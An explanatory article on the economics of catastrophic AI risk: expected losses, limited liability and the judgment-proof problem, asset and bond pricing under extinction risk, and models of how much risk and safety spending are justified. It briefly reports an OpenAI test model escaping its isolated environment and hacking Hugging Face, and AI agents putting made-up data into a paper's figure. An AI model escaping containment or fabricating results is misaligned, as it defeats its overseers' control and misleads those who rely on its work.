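# How markets and company strategy respond to low-probability catastrophic risks from AI development

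## Expected losses and who bears them

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that an AI system, or people using one, will do harm on the scale of a whole society or larger. Existential risk is the risk of harm that would end humanity or permanently cripple it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, take these risks in the ordinary course of business with money raised from investors. Economists have long studied similar arrangements in nuclear power, oil drilling and chemicals, where one party earns the profit and an accident may harm other people.

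Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, at an offer price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. By the close of the first day it was worth $1.75 trillion, or about $1.27 trillion counting only the shares then outstanding, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Two months before the listing, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems do what their builders intend) at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A few ideas from economics explain why an investor could believe Hubinger and still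 buy the shares.

### The basic terms

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. If a coding agent has a 1% chance of wiping a customer's database, and the database would cost $5 million to rebuild, the expected loss is $50,000. Tail risk is the risk of a very unlikely and very harmful outcome, such as a model supplying a terrorist with the missing step in making a pathogen. The expected loss from a tail risk is calculated the same way, but the inputs are hard to estimate from experience. Ten years without such an attack would be likely whether the yearly chance were one in a thousand or one in a million.

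An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. If a criminal uses a chatbot subscription to break into a hospital's computers, the harm can fall on patients who had no part in the sale, yet the criminal pays the same monthly fee as anyone else.

Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares. Someone who bought Anthropic at its offer price of $83 can lose at most $83 a share. The victims of an accident can sue the company, but except in unusual cases they cannot claim shareholders' personal assets.

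Diversification means holding many assets so that their separate losses average out. An investor who owns Anthropic, Alphabet and Microsoft need not care much which of them has the best model. A disaster that shut data centres everywhere would hurt all three at once, so no mix of AI shares would protect against it.

The efficient-market hypothesis holds that an asset's price already reflects the available information about it, because anyone who noticed that the price had missed something could trade on it. Hubinger's post had more than 10 million views, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, so under this hypothesis the price people paid for Anthropic shares in November already reflected it. But a share's price reflects what its owner can expect to receive, so even a perfectly efficient price would account for the profits the company would lose in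 a disaster but leave out nearly everything other people would lose.

### Three kinds of loss

How much of a loss shareholders bear depends on its size relative to the company. OpenAI stayed in business after an AI model it was testing in an isolated environment escaped in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some companies could also survive much larger accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines which developers could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. When a company can pay, and the courts make it pay, its shareholders bear the whole cost and have an ordinary financial reason to prevent the loss.

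The same $20 billion could have bankrupted a smaller developer. Based on finances in mid-2025, Trout judged this very plausible for startups such as Mistral and Cohere, whose yearly revenues were around $30 million and $100 million. Anthropic and OpenAI might have avoided bankruptcy by raising more capital, provided the accident had not scared investors away. Anthropic can now absorb a much larger loss, having since raised $107.3 billion in and alongside its listing. If a developer does go bankrupt, its shareholders lose no more than their investment, and the victims bear whatever losses the company cannot pay. Markets would still be operating, so an investor who foresaw the bankruptcy could profit by betting against the company.

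After a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, there would be no courts to award damages and no exchanges to trade on. A trader who had foreseen it could not collect any winnings, and so would have much less motive to trade on the information beforehand. Interest rates might still move, since people who expect to die soon have less reason to save. Commercial insurers cannot cover such a loss either. But Trout adds that if smaller catastrophes and existential ones have overlapping causes, measures against the smaller ones should also reduce the existential risk.

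### A worked example

Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value at its offer price. It can build a new model that would add $100 billion to its value but carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would cost the world $200 trillion and wipe out the company.

The International Monetary Fund projects that the world economy will produce $123.6 trillion in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, so a $200 trillion disaster would cost about nineteen months of global output. That total can include deaths if each life is given a dollar value. American policymakers use around $10 million, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, and at that rate $200 trillion corresponds to 20 million deaths, which is far short of extinction.

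The expected social loss is 0.1% of $200 trillion, or $200 billion. The project's $100 billion gain offsets only half of this, so the project leaves the world $100 billion worse off on average. Shareholders can lose at most their $1.6 trillion in equity, so their expected loss is $1.6 billion and their average net gain is $98.4 billion. The other $198.4 billion of expected loss is an externality.

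The calculation leaves out benefits to anyone except shareholders. If customers and the public gained more than $100 billion beyond what they paid, the project would be worth the risk for society too, and people who favour building such models quickly usually have such gains in mind. The calculation also treats shareholders as if this stock were all they had at stake. Their other investments would fall in the disaster, and they might die in it. Both give them some reason to object, though each shareholder bears only a small part of a loss that falls on everyone.

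### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" when it cannot pay the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that an injurer with $30,000 in assets treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, because $30,000 is all it can lose.

In the model, x is what the injurer spends on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, L is the harm, and y is the injurer's assets, with y smaller than L. Society does best at the level of care that minimises

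x + p(x)L.

An injurer who is neutral about risk, and who must pay for any harm it causes as far as its assets go, minimises

x + p(x)y

instead. It will therefore take up activities that it ought to leave alone. It goes ahead whenever its benefit exceeds x + p(x)y, even if the benefit is smaller than x + p(x)L. Shavell gives the case of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage. In the AI example, leaving aside the cost of care, the benefit of $100 billion clears the private hurdle of $1.6 billion easily and fails the social one of $200 billion.

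An injurer that goes ahead also takes too little care. It stops spending on precaution when another dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected damages. With L at $200 trillion and y at $1.6 trillion, another dollar spent at that point would still reduce expected harm by about $125. Shavell shows that an injurer with low enough assets takes no care at all.

The problem is milder where companies are liable only for negligence, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing, which gives it a strong reason to take that care. But a court has to know what proper care is. Hubinger says his own company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human.

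Trout doubts that the judgment-proof problem is the main flaw in AI developers' incentives. The biggest developers can pay $20 billion, and Shavell's model includes only a company's current assets, although a bankrupt company also loses its future profits. Trout reviews work by Evans and Gilpatric, which finds that the possible loss of future profits can make a company more or less careful. A company that mainly fears a ruinous accident may take more care than is efficient, while one that mainly fears running out of money takes even less than Shavell's model predicts. A startup with heavy losses seems closer to the second case. Trout also thinks that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover an accident.

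These are good objections for a $20 billion accident, but they weaken the worked example less. It already uses the company's market value, which reflects the future profits that investors expect, and the gap is still 125-fold. Even Apple, the most valuable company in the S&P 500 at $5.1 trillion, is worth only about a fortieth of what a $200 trillion disaster would cost.

The size of the potential losses also makes most of the remedies inadequate. Shavell considers compulsory insurance, minimum assets, liability for owners and other connected parties, safety regulation and criminal penalties. Making owners liable helps only to the extent that they have assets of their own and some control over the company, and no group of owners has $200 trillion. A minimum-asset rule would exclude companies that could pay for the expected harm but not the actual harm. Regulation has the great advantage here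 of not depending on anyone's ability to pay, but its effectiveness is limited by the regulator's knowledge, and a company that follows the rules still pays nothing for the remaining risk.

### A probability that nobody can measure

Everything so far rests on the figure of 0.1%, which is an assumption. Other values give other answers:

| Chance of disaster | Expected loss to society | Net result for society | Expected loss to shareholders | Net result for shareholders |
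|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $20 billion | +$80 billion | $0.16 billion | +$99.8 billion |
| 0.05% | $100 billion | 0 | $0.8 billion | +$99.2 billion |
| 0.1% | $200 billion | −$100 billion | $1.6 billion | +$98.4 billion |
| 1% | $2 trillion | −$1.9 trillion | $16 billion | +$84 billion |
| 6.25% | $12.5 trillion | −$12.4 trillion | $100 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $20 trillion | −$19.9 trillion | $160 billion | −$60 billion |

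The project benefits society if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.05%, and it benefits shareholders if the probability is below 6.25%. Between those thresholds, shareholders gain while society as a whole loses. Raising the probability from 0.01% to 0.1% makes the project harmful to society but reduces shareholders' expected gain of nearly $100 billion by only about $1.4 billion. The people who decide whether to proceed therefore have little financial reason to find out which probability is right.

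Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects widely differing estimates of p(doom), insiders' term for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10% to 25%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10% to 20% but calls such numbers wild guesses. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, thinks the danger is far smaller than that of nuclear war. These estimates are not directly comparable, because some cover only extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

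Public statements about the risk may be biased in either direction. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, told the BBC that some of the warnings could be "PR and marketing" before the big stock listings. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's post, says executives sound calmer in the press than in private. According to International Business Times, Hubinger rates the risk from current models as low but worries about what they may become.

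The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert estimate is 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates rise to 1% and 10%. Experts consider smaller disasters much more likely, with a median estimate of 62% for an AI event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Such a loss might ruin a small company but not a large one.

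These estimates cover AI development worldwide over years or decades, but the company in the worked example has to know how much risk its one model adds. Still, if a project accounted for a twentieth of a 1% risk, it would reach society's break-even point of 0.05%, which was calculated for a much smaller disaster than the one in the survey.

Economic models suggest that even low estimates of the risk justify heavy spending on prevention. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a 1% risk as consistent with LeCun's view and find that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove it. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, without giving any weight to future generations. The two estimates differ widely and vary with how one values lives and growth, but neither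 depends on a high probability of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, reach a similar conclusion using the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use.

Shareholders have much less at stake than the world does, which raises two questions that are hard to answer by theory alone. The first is whether share prices reflect the risk at all, and whether anyone could detect it if they did. At a 0.1% chance of disaster, the expected loss is a thousandth of the company's value, before any extra return that investors demand for bearing a risk they cannot diversify away. By comparison, Anthropic's shares rose 17% in a day. The second question is whether reducing the risk is profitable. Halving the chance of disaster would be worth $100 billion to the world and $0.8 billion to the company's owners, so a precaution that cost $5 billion would lose the owners money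 unless customers, staff, lenders or governments rewarded it.

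## How catastrophic risk should appear in asset prices

The effect of catastrophic risk on asset prices depends on whether anyone would survive the catastrophe. Safe assets become more valuable today if the disaster would leave people alive but poorer, and less valuable if it would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to collect.

The standard theory starts from the fact that people value an extra dollar more when they are poor. They will pay more today for a dollar that arrives in a depression than for one that arrives in a boom, even if the two are equally likely. The stochastic discount factor, M, is the weight investors put today on a dollar paid in a given future state of the world. The price of an asset is the average of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its weight:

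price = E[M × payoff],

where E stands for the probability-weighted average. A safe bond that protects against inflation pays the same in every state, so its price is simply the average of M. This is why Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, study bonds. A share price can move because investors expect different profits or because M has changed, and the price alone does not reveal which.

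### The interest-rate formula

The real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation, can be derived from M by pricing a bond that pays one unit of consumption a year from now. People's impatience multiplies the bond's value by e^(−ρ). The risk that everyone will be dead by then multiplies it by the chance of survival, about e^(−p).

People will probably also be richer next year, so the extra unit will matter less to them. Economists usually assume that its value falls with consumption C as C^(−γ). If consumption grows by G, measured in logarithms, the value of the unit is multiplied by e^(−γG). Nobody knows G in advance, but if it follows a bell curve with mean g and standard deviation σ, then the average of e^(−γG) is e^(−γg + γ²σ²/2). Multiplying the three factors gives the price of the bond, and the interest rate is minus the logarithm of that price:

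r = ρ + p + γg − γ²σ²/2.

- r is the yearly real interest rate on a safe bond.
- ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future merely because it is later.
- p is the yearly probability of extinction.
- γ is aversion to unequal consumption over time. In this model the same number also measures aversion to risk.
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption.
- σ is the uncertainty about that growth.

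*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) derives the formula without p. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies it to AI and counts extinction risk as part of ρ. People who expect to be much richer want to spend some of the money now, so they save less and borrow more, and the interest rate rises until enough of them are willing to lend. People who expect to die also save less, which raises the rate too. Uncertainty lowers the rate, because people save more when they fear a bad year.

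With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and no uncertainty, Chow and colleagues get an interest rate of 2% when growth is 1%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. The effects of smaller changes are easier to compare in a table, here with ρ at 1% and γ at 2:

| Expectation | p | g | σ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 0 | 1% | 2% | 2.92% |
| Extinction risk | 2% | 1% | 2% | 4.92% |
| Faster growth | 0 | 2% | 2% | 4.92% |
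| Some of both | 1% | 1.5% | 2% | 4.92% |
| Faster but very uncertain growth | 0 | 2% | 10.2% | 2.92% |

Someone who saw the rate rise from 2.92% to 4.92% could not tell whether investors had become hopeful or frightened. In the last row, investors expect growth to double, but the rate does not change.

Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, or more than 1% a year. If bond investors agreed with him, the ten-year rate would be at least one percentage point higher under the formula. A 1% chance over the decade would add only a tenth of a point.

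Chow and colleagues find that extinction risk raises interest rates in every type of model they review, including models in which people cannot borrow freely and models with overlapping generations. Growth raises rates less reliably. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that enriches everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. The same holds if AI keeps inventing new goods that make extra money as desirable as before. In either case, a jump in rates would be a clearer sign of extinction risk.

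Faster growth may even lower the safe interest rate. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds grows from 6% to over 20%. Andrews and Farboodi explain that such results can arise if the gains from AI go to people who own risky assets, because the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may then expect to consume less, even in a booming economy. The g in the formula is the growth of these households' consumption, which may not resemble GDP growth.

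### Disasters that people survive

Robert Barro's 2006 rare-disaster model covers wars and depressions in which consumption collapses but people survive and safe bonds still pay. Bondholders need the money more when they are much poorer, so the risk of such a disaster raises bond prices and lowers the safe interest rate.

One expression covers both this case and extinction. Suppose a disaster has a yearly probability q, and afterwards a dollar is worth m times what it would have been worth without the disaster. The risk changes the interest rate by approximately

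q(1 − m).

Suppose a catastrophe has annual probability q, and let m be the marginal utility of consumption after it divided by the marginal utility before. If the catastrophe is extinction, m is zero, so the risk-free interest rate rises by q. If people survive but consumption falls by a fraction b, m is (1 − b)^(−γ), where γ is relative risk aversion. This is more than one, so the rate falls.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, cites work by Barro and co-authors on 24 relatively developed countries over about a century. They put the yearly chance of entering a disaster at 1.7% and the average fall in consumption at 30%. With γ at 2, a dollar is then worth 2.04 times as much as usual, and the risk lowers the safe rate by about 1.8 percentage points. A 1.7% yearly risk of extinction would raise it by 1.7 points. (The calculation squeezes into a single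 year a collapse that took several years on average, so it is only a rough guide.)

Investors who worry about AI probably worry about both human extinction and disasters that people would survive. If they saw a 1% yearly chance that AI kills everyone and another 1% chance that it cuts consumption by 30%, the first risk would raise the interest rate by 1 percentage point and the second would lower it by 1.04 points. The interest rate would therefore barely change, despite a combined 2% yearly chance of catastrophe.

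The effect of a survivable AI disaster on government bond yields depends partly on how much of their debt governments would repay. If they repaid less than about half after the 30% collapse, bonds would no longer be a good refuge, and the risk would raise yields instead of lowering them.

### Why nobody can profit from predicting extinction

A security that pays only if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing today, however likely extinction is, because nobody would be alive to collect. For the same reason, prediction market prices don't reveal the probability of extinction. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2036 if humanity has survived. It is worth the same as a safe bond that pays $1 in 2036, since the bond is also useful only if its owner is alive. A contract that pays if humanity is extinct is worth zero, so a market in the two contracts would show a 0% chance of extinction even if every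 trader believed it was 50%.

Andrews and Farboodi give a more general version of this result. Take two assets with payoffs Y and Y′ on the same future date. The ratio of their prices is

E[M × Y] / E[M × Y′] = E[M × Y | M > 0] / E[M × Y′ | M > 0].

The vertical bar means that the average covers only futures in which M is above zero, so money still has value. The two sides are equal because the probability of reaching such a future multiplies both prices and cancels out. Suppose a bond that pays in 2036 costs $80 and a claim on a company's value in 2036 costs $160. If investors come to believe in a 10% chance of extinction before then, and nothing else changes, the prices fall to $72 and $144, and the claim still costs twice as much as the bond.

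So the relative prices of two assets that pay on the same date carry no information about the probability of extinction. Andrews and Farboodi therefore attribute any change in such a ratio to something other than that probability. Ordinary shares do not fit the result perfectly, because they pay dividends over many years. A risk of extinction in the 2040s would reduce the value of a share more than that of a ten-year bond. But comparing payments on different dates raises the same problem as using interest rates, because faster growth can have the same effect as extinction risk.

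M would also be zero if AI made everything so plentiful that nobody wanted anything more, because an extra dollar would then be worthless. Andrews and Farboodi treat this case the same way as extinction, and nobody can distinguish the two by looking at a bond price.

Someone who expects human extinction can still act on that belief by borrowing and spending. A person who borrows $100,000 for ten years at 3% can spend the money now and will owe about $134,000 only if the world still exists. Such borrowing is how extinction risk would raise interest rates. But it gives the forecaster a decade of higher spending, not more capital to bet with, and banks limit how much anyone can borrow. A hedge fund could instead bet against long-term bonds and profit if other investors became frightened in time. It would then be forecasting a change of opinion, which may come too late or never, even if the danger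 is real.

### AI shares as insurance

The price of AI shares could also rise because investors fear AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a household that worries about a sudden leap in AI that would make the economy richer but the household poorer, because its wages would shrink while the profits went to the owners of AI companies. Shares in those companies would do well just when the household needed money, so it pays extra for them, much as people pay for fire insurance.

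In the main example, the leap (the "singularity" of the title) raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. With a risk aversion of 4, it then values a dollar about 3.2 times as much as before. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, because they rise from 15% to 32% of total consumption while that total also grows. Dividends on other shares grow by only 20%.

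Chen reports prices as multiples of the yearly dividend. With no chance of a singularity, the model's formula puts all shares at about 9.5 times dividends. At a yearly chance of 1%, AI shares trade at 26.5 times dividends and other shares at 13.3. A small probability of a very bad outcome for the household doubles the price of AI shares relative to other shares.

Chen then supposes that a fifth of singularities kill everyone. The multiples fall to 20.5 for AI shares and 12.0 for the other group. AI shares lose more because their value as insurance disappears if no one survives. Most of the fall occurs because Chen keeps the total yearly chance of a singularity at 1%, which reduces the chance of a survivable one to 0.8% and leaves less to insure against. With a 0.8% chance and no extinction, the multiples are 21.2 and 12.3. Adding a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction lowers the AI multiple only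 to 20.5 and hardly changes the ratio between the two groups. Extinction risk would be about as hard to see in these multiples as in the price ratios of Andrews and Farboodi.

The insurance effect depends on households being unable to buy enough of the assets that would protect them. Founders hold much of the equity in AI companies, and some of the companies that would profit from a singularity do not exist yet. If households could buy into all of them, most of the premium would disappear. Anthropic's listing has opened one large company to households, but they still cannot invest in companies that have not been founded.

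Chen also argues that people who cannot insure themselves may want to stop AI even when its total benefits exceed its costs. In one example, a household with a risk aversion of 10 would block development even though a good singularity is more than twice as likely as a bad one. Government transfers could help, because a large enough boom would leave plenty to share even if the government wasted much of it.

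AI agents wrote the body of the paper, while Chen wrote the preface and most of an appendix on how the agents worked. Chen, who works at the Federal Reserve Board, supplied a page-and-a-half outline and 25 tests. Agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model planned improvements, made them and checked the results in a loop. Chen chose the best of five drafts, ran the loop on it and fixed a few errors by hand. In the preface, Chen acknowledges remaining faults, including that the proposition about blocking AI is wrong as written. It holds only without extinction risk, and Chen blames the outline for the error. An early draft also had made-up data in its opening figure, which was not fixed until the fourth round.

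The pricing results look sounder. The published formula reproduces the multiples for ordinary shares, and the mechanism comes from earlier work by Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas on how innovation displaces existing firms and workers. But the model cannot establish that real investors think this way, because AI share prices would also be high if investors simply expected high profits.

### How much extinction risk is worth taking

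In the interest-rate formula, extinction risk raises the rate by p no matter how much people mind dying, because a bond's price reflects only that people cannot use money after they die. Estimating what avoiding extinction is worth requires a value for life itself, which Charles Jones of Stanford includes in two related calculations.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises consumption by a rate g but carries a probability δ of killing everyone. One more year costs δ times the value of being alive and gains g times the value of extra consumption. Society should continue until the two are equal, which happens when

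v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u(c) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption. So v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6.

Suppose the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so g/δ is 10. Society should run it until the value of life rises from 6 years of consumption to 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, γ. When γ is 1, the value of life rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so people must become 55 times richer before they stop. That takes 40 years and exposes them to a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the value of life rises almost in proportion to consumption. Consumption then has to rise by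 only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% total risk of extinction. When γ is 3, the accepted risk is 2%.

The sensitivity comes from what money can do for people who already have a lot of it. With γ above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can raise. Jones shows this with a second model, in which society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. The table gives the largest risk worth taking for three different rewards:

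| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 3, even infinite wealth does not justify a 3% chance of extinction. Longer lives might justify a much larger gamble. If AI halved the death rate, life expectancy in the model would double from 100 to 200 years, and both this gain and the loss from extinction are measured in years of life. The hope that AI will cure cancer is therefore a better argument for taking risks than the hope that it will make people rich.

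The results are also sensitive to the level of risk. In the first model, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% reduces g/δ to 5, which is below 6, so society should not run the AI at all. Jones invented both figures for illustration. The model also leaves out safety research, which could make it worthwhile to wait for a lower risk. In the model, a certainty that 10% of people die is exactly as bad as a 10% chance that everyone dies, although many people would consider the second much worse.

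In this model, rich people should be more cautious than poor people because they gain less from extra consumption. By that logic, the wealthy founders of AI companies should be among the most cautious people, unless they are unusually tolerant of risk or expect AI to lengthen their lives.

### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones's 2025 paper assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks what share of income, s, people should spend to make it safer. The answer follows from comparing the last dollar of safety spending with the last dollar of consumption:

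s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

η, the effectiveness of spending, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. δ is now the one-time risk of extinction over the next decade or so. V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and yearly consumption per person is about $56,000, V is around 180. With η at 0.01 and δ at 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 1.8% of income on reducing the risk.

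Jones considers these figures cautious. His full model assumes that spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending one year's entire GDP would achieve half of that reduction. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, compared with 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% and 23.2% if it is 2%. For comparison, the United States gave up almost 4% of GDP in the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of around 0.3%.

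Jones keeps risk aversion at 2 throughout. Solving his equation with other values, and leaving the value of life at $10 million, gives safety spending of about 18% of GDP for a risk aversion of 1 and 14% for a risk aversion of 3. The effect is far smaller than in *The A.I. Dilemma*, where risk aversion determines how much people want the wealth they are gambling for. In Jones's model, it affects only how much they miss the money they spend on safety.

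The effectiveness of spending matters much more. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. But in a third of them it was zero, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. It is also zero under his main assumptions if the risk is only 0.1%. In this model, a low probability of losing everyone's life does not justify a large budget unless the spending would reduce the risk enough.

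*The Economics of p(doom)* also finds that the level of extinction risk worth accepting is extremely sensitive to risk aversion. It concludes that society spends too little on AI safety even when γ is 1, the value at which Jones's planner accepts the most risk. The two results are compatible, since someone willing to take a large risk for a large reward would still prefer to reduce that risk. Both analyses share a limitation of the interest-rate formula, which uses γ to measure both dislike of risk and dislike of unequal consumption over time, although a person could feel strongly about only one of them.

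### Whether expected value works for fat tails

These calculations all multiply each loss by its probability and add the results. Weitzman argued in a paper on climate change that this sum has no finite value for some catastrophes, and he proved it in what economists call the dismal theorem.

The theorem concerns fat tails. The probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly in a fat-tailed distribution than in a bell curve, so they may dominate the average instead of adding little to it. The derivation of the interest rate assumed that growth follows a bell curve with a known spread, σ. Weitzman supposes that people have to estimate σ from a limited number of observations. They must allow for the possibility that it is much larger than those observations suggest, which gives their forecast a fat tail even if growth follows a bell curve.

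The average of e^(−γG) is now infinite, because as we consider deeper levels of poverty, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability of being that poor falls. People should therefore be willing to give up any amount of consumption today for one guaranteed unit in the future, so a safe bond would have an infinite price. No finite amount of data would solve this problem, because catastrophes are by definition rare in the data.

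Weitzman took the infinite result as a sign that the model lacked a limit on how bad things could get, not as a reason for society to spend everything it has on preventing climate change. To set that limit, he proposed something like the value of a statistical life, but for civilisation as a whole. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on that value, which nobody knows. He estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these figures crude, but argued that such uncertainty is a reason to take the danger more seriously.

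Nordhaus replies that the theorem depends on two strong assumptions. One is that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. This assumption implies that they should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000, which no society would do. If near-zero consumption is terrible but not infinitely so, the theorem no longer gives an infinite result.

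The other assumption is that the tail is fat enough. Nordhaus works through a simple case in which the probability density of very low consumption c is proportional to c^k. A smaller k means a fatter tail. The value of an extra unit is c^(−γ), so the average involves c^(k − γ), which has a finite sum near zero only if

γ < k + 1.

A fat tail therefore causes trouble only if it is fat relative to people's aversion to risk. Nordhaus estimates k from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, getting about 4.2 for all disasters and 2.4 for the very worst. He takes 3 as a representative value. Risk aversion would then have to be at least 4 to cause trouble, which he considers higher than people normally show.

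That margin is small. Chen's model of AI shares uses a risk aversion of 4, which exceeds the threshold of 3.4 when k is 2.4. A version of the same problem appears in one of Chen's examples, where output rises tenfold, the household's consumption halves, and AI shares become so valuable as insurance that they have no finite price.

Nordhaus's data are also a weak guide to AI. When each country in his sample collapsed, most of the world was still functioning and could trade with it or send aid. No historical record covers a disaster that strikes everywhere at once. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) shows mathematically how AI losses could have a fat tail if systems change abruptly at some threshold, but it has no data on whether they do.

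Another objection is that the theorem shows the expected loss may be infinite but does not compare policies. Nordhaus points out that if nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect how much people spend on stopping smaller ones. For AI, the relevant quantity is therefore how much a precaution reduces the risk, which also determines whether spending a lot or nothing is optimal in Jones's model.

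Weitzman defended the theorem in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), but Weitzman (2011) put less weight on its technical details than on the basic ideas about fat tails and catastrophe. Those ideas apply unevenly to AI. In his model, the value that survivors of a disaster put on a dollar rises without limit as they get poorer. If nobody survives, that value drops to zero. The theorem's infinity therefore comes from futures in which people are barely alive. Extinction itself is a finite loss if one gives life a finite value, as Jones does.

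Expected value can then be calculated, but the result depends on the value placed on life, as Weitzman warned. In Jones's spending model, the best level of spending is 8.3% of GDP if a life is valued at $5 million, 15.8% at $10 million and 20.2% at $15 million.

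## What bond yields show

If investors expected AI to cause either explosive growth or human extinction within a few decades, long-term real interest rates should be high, because people who expect to be much richer or dead have less reason to save. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish published an essay pointing out that these rates were low. The 30-year real rate in the United States averaged 0.7% in 2022, was below zero in March and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted an annual loss of purchasing power until it matured.

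These rates come from bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. In the United States, these are Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities, or TIPS. Their yield is already a real interest rate, so calculating it doesn't require a forecast of inflation.

### What rates would be if markets expected transformative AI

Chow and colleagues estimated how high rates should have been by putting forecasts of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) into a version of the interest-rate formula. Their main forecast, from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gives a 2% chance of arrival each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% after that. If the AI arrives, there is a 15% chance that it kills everyone and an 85% chance that the economy grows by 30% a year from then on. Without it, growth stays at 1.8%.

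With no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8%. Shorter timelines raise the 30-year rate a great deal:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra's forecast) | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Real rates had never gone above 5% in the data Chow and colleagues used, so they concluded that markets were decisively rejecting timelines of ten years or less. The model's starting point of 2.8% was well above the actual 1.6%, but they argue that it predicts changes more reliably than levels.

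The results depend much less on whether the AI is dangerous. Increasing the chance that it kills everyone from 0% to 100% raises the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. So even if the model is exactly right, we can infer from interest rates when investors expect transformative AI, but almost nothing about whether they expect to survive it.

Chow and colleagues also compared real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth. Taken literally, the American rate at the end of 2022 predicted growth of 2.6% a year for the next decade, and the British rate predicted 0.7%. But the periods overlap and the four economies tend to boom and slump together, so there are far fewer independent cases than data points.

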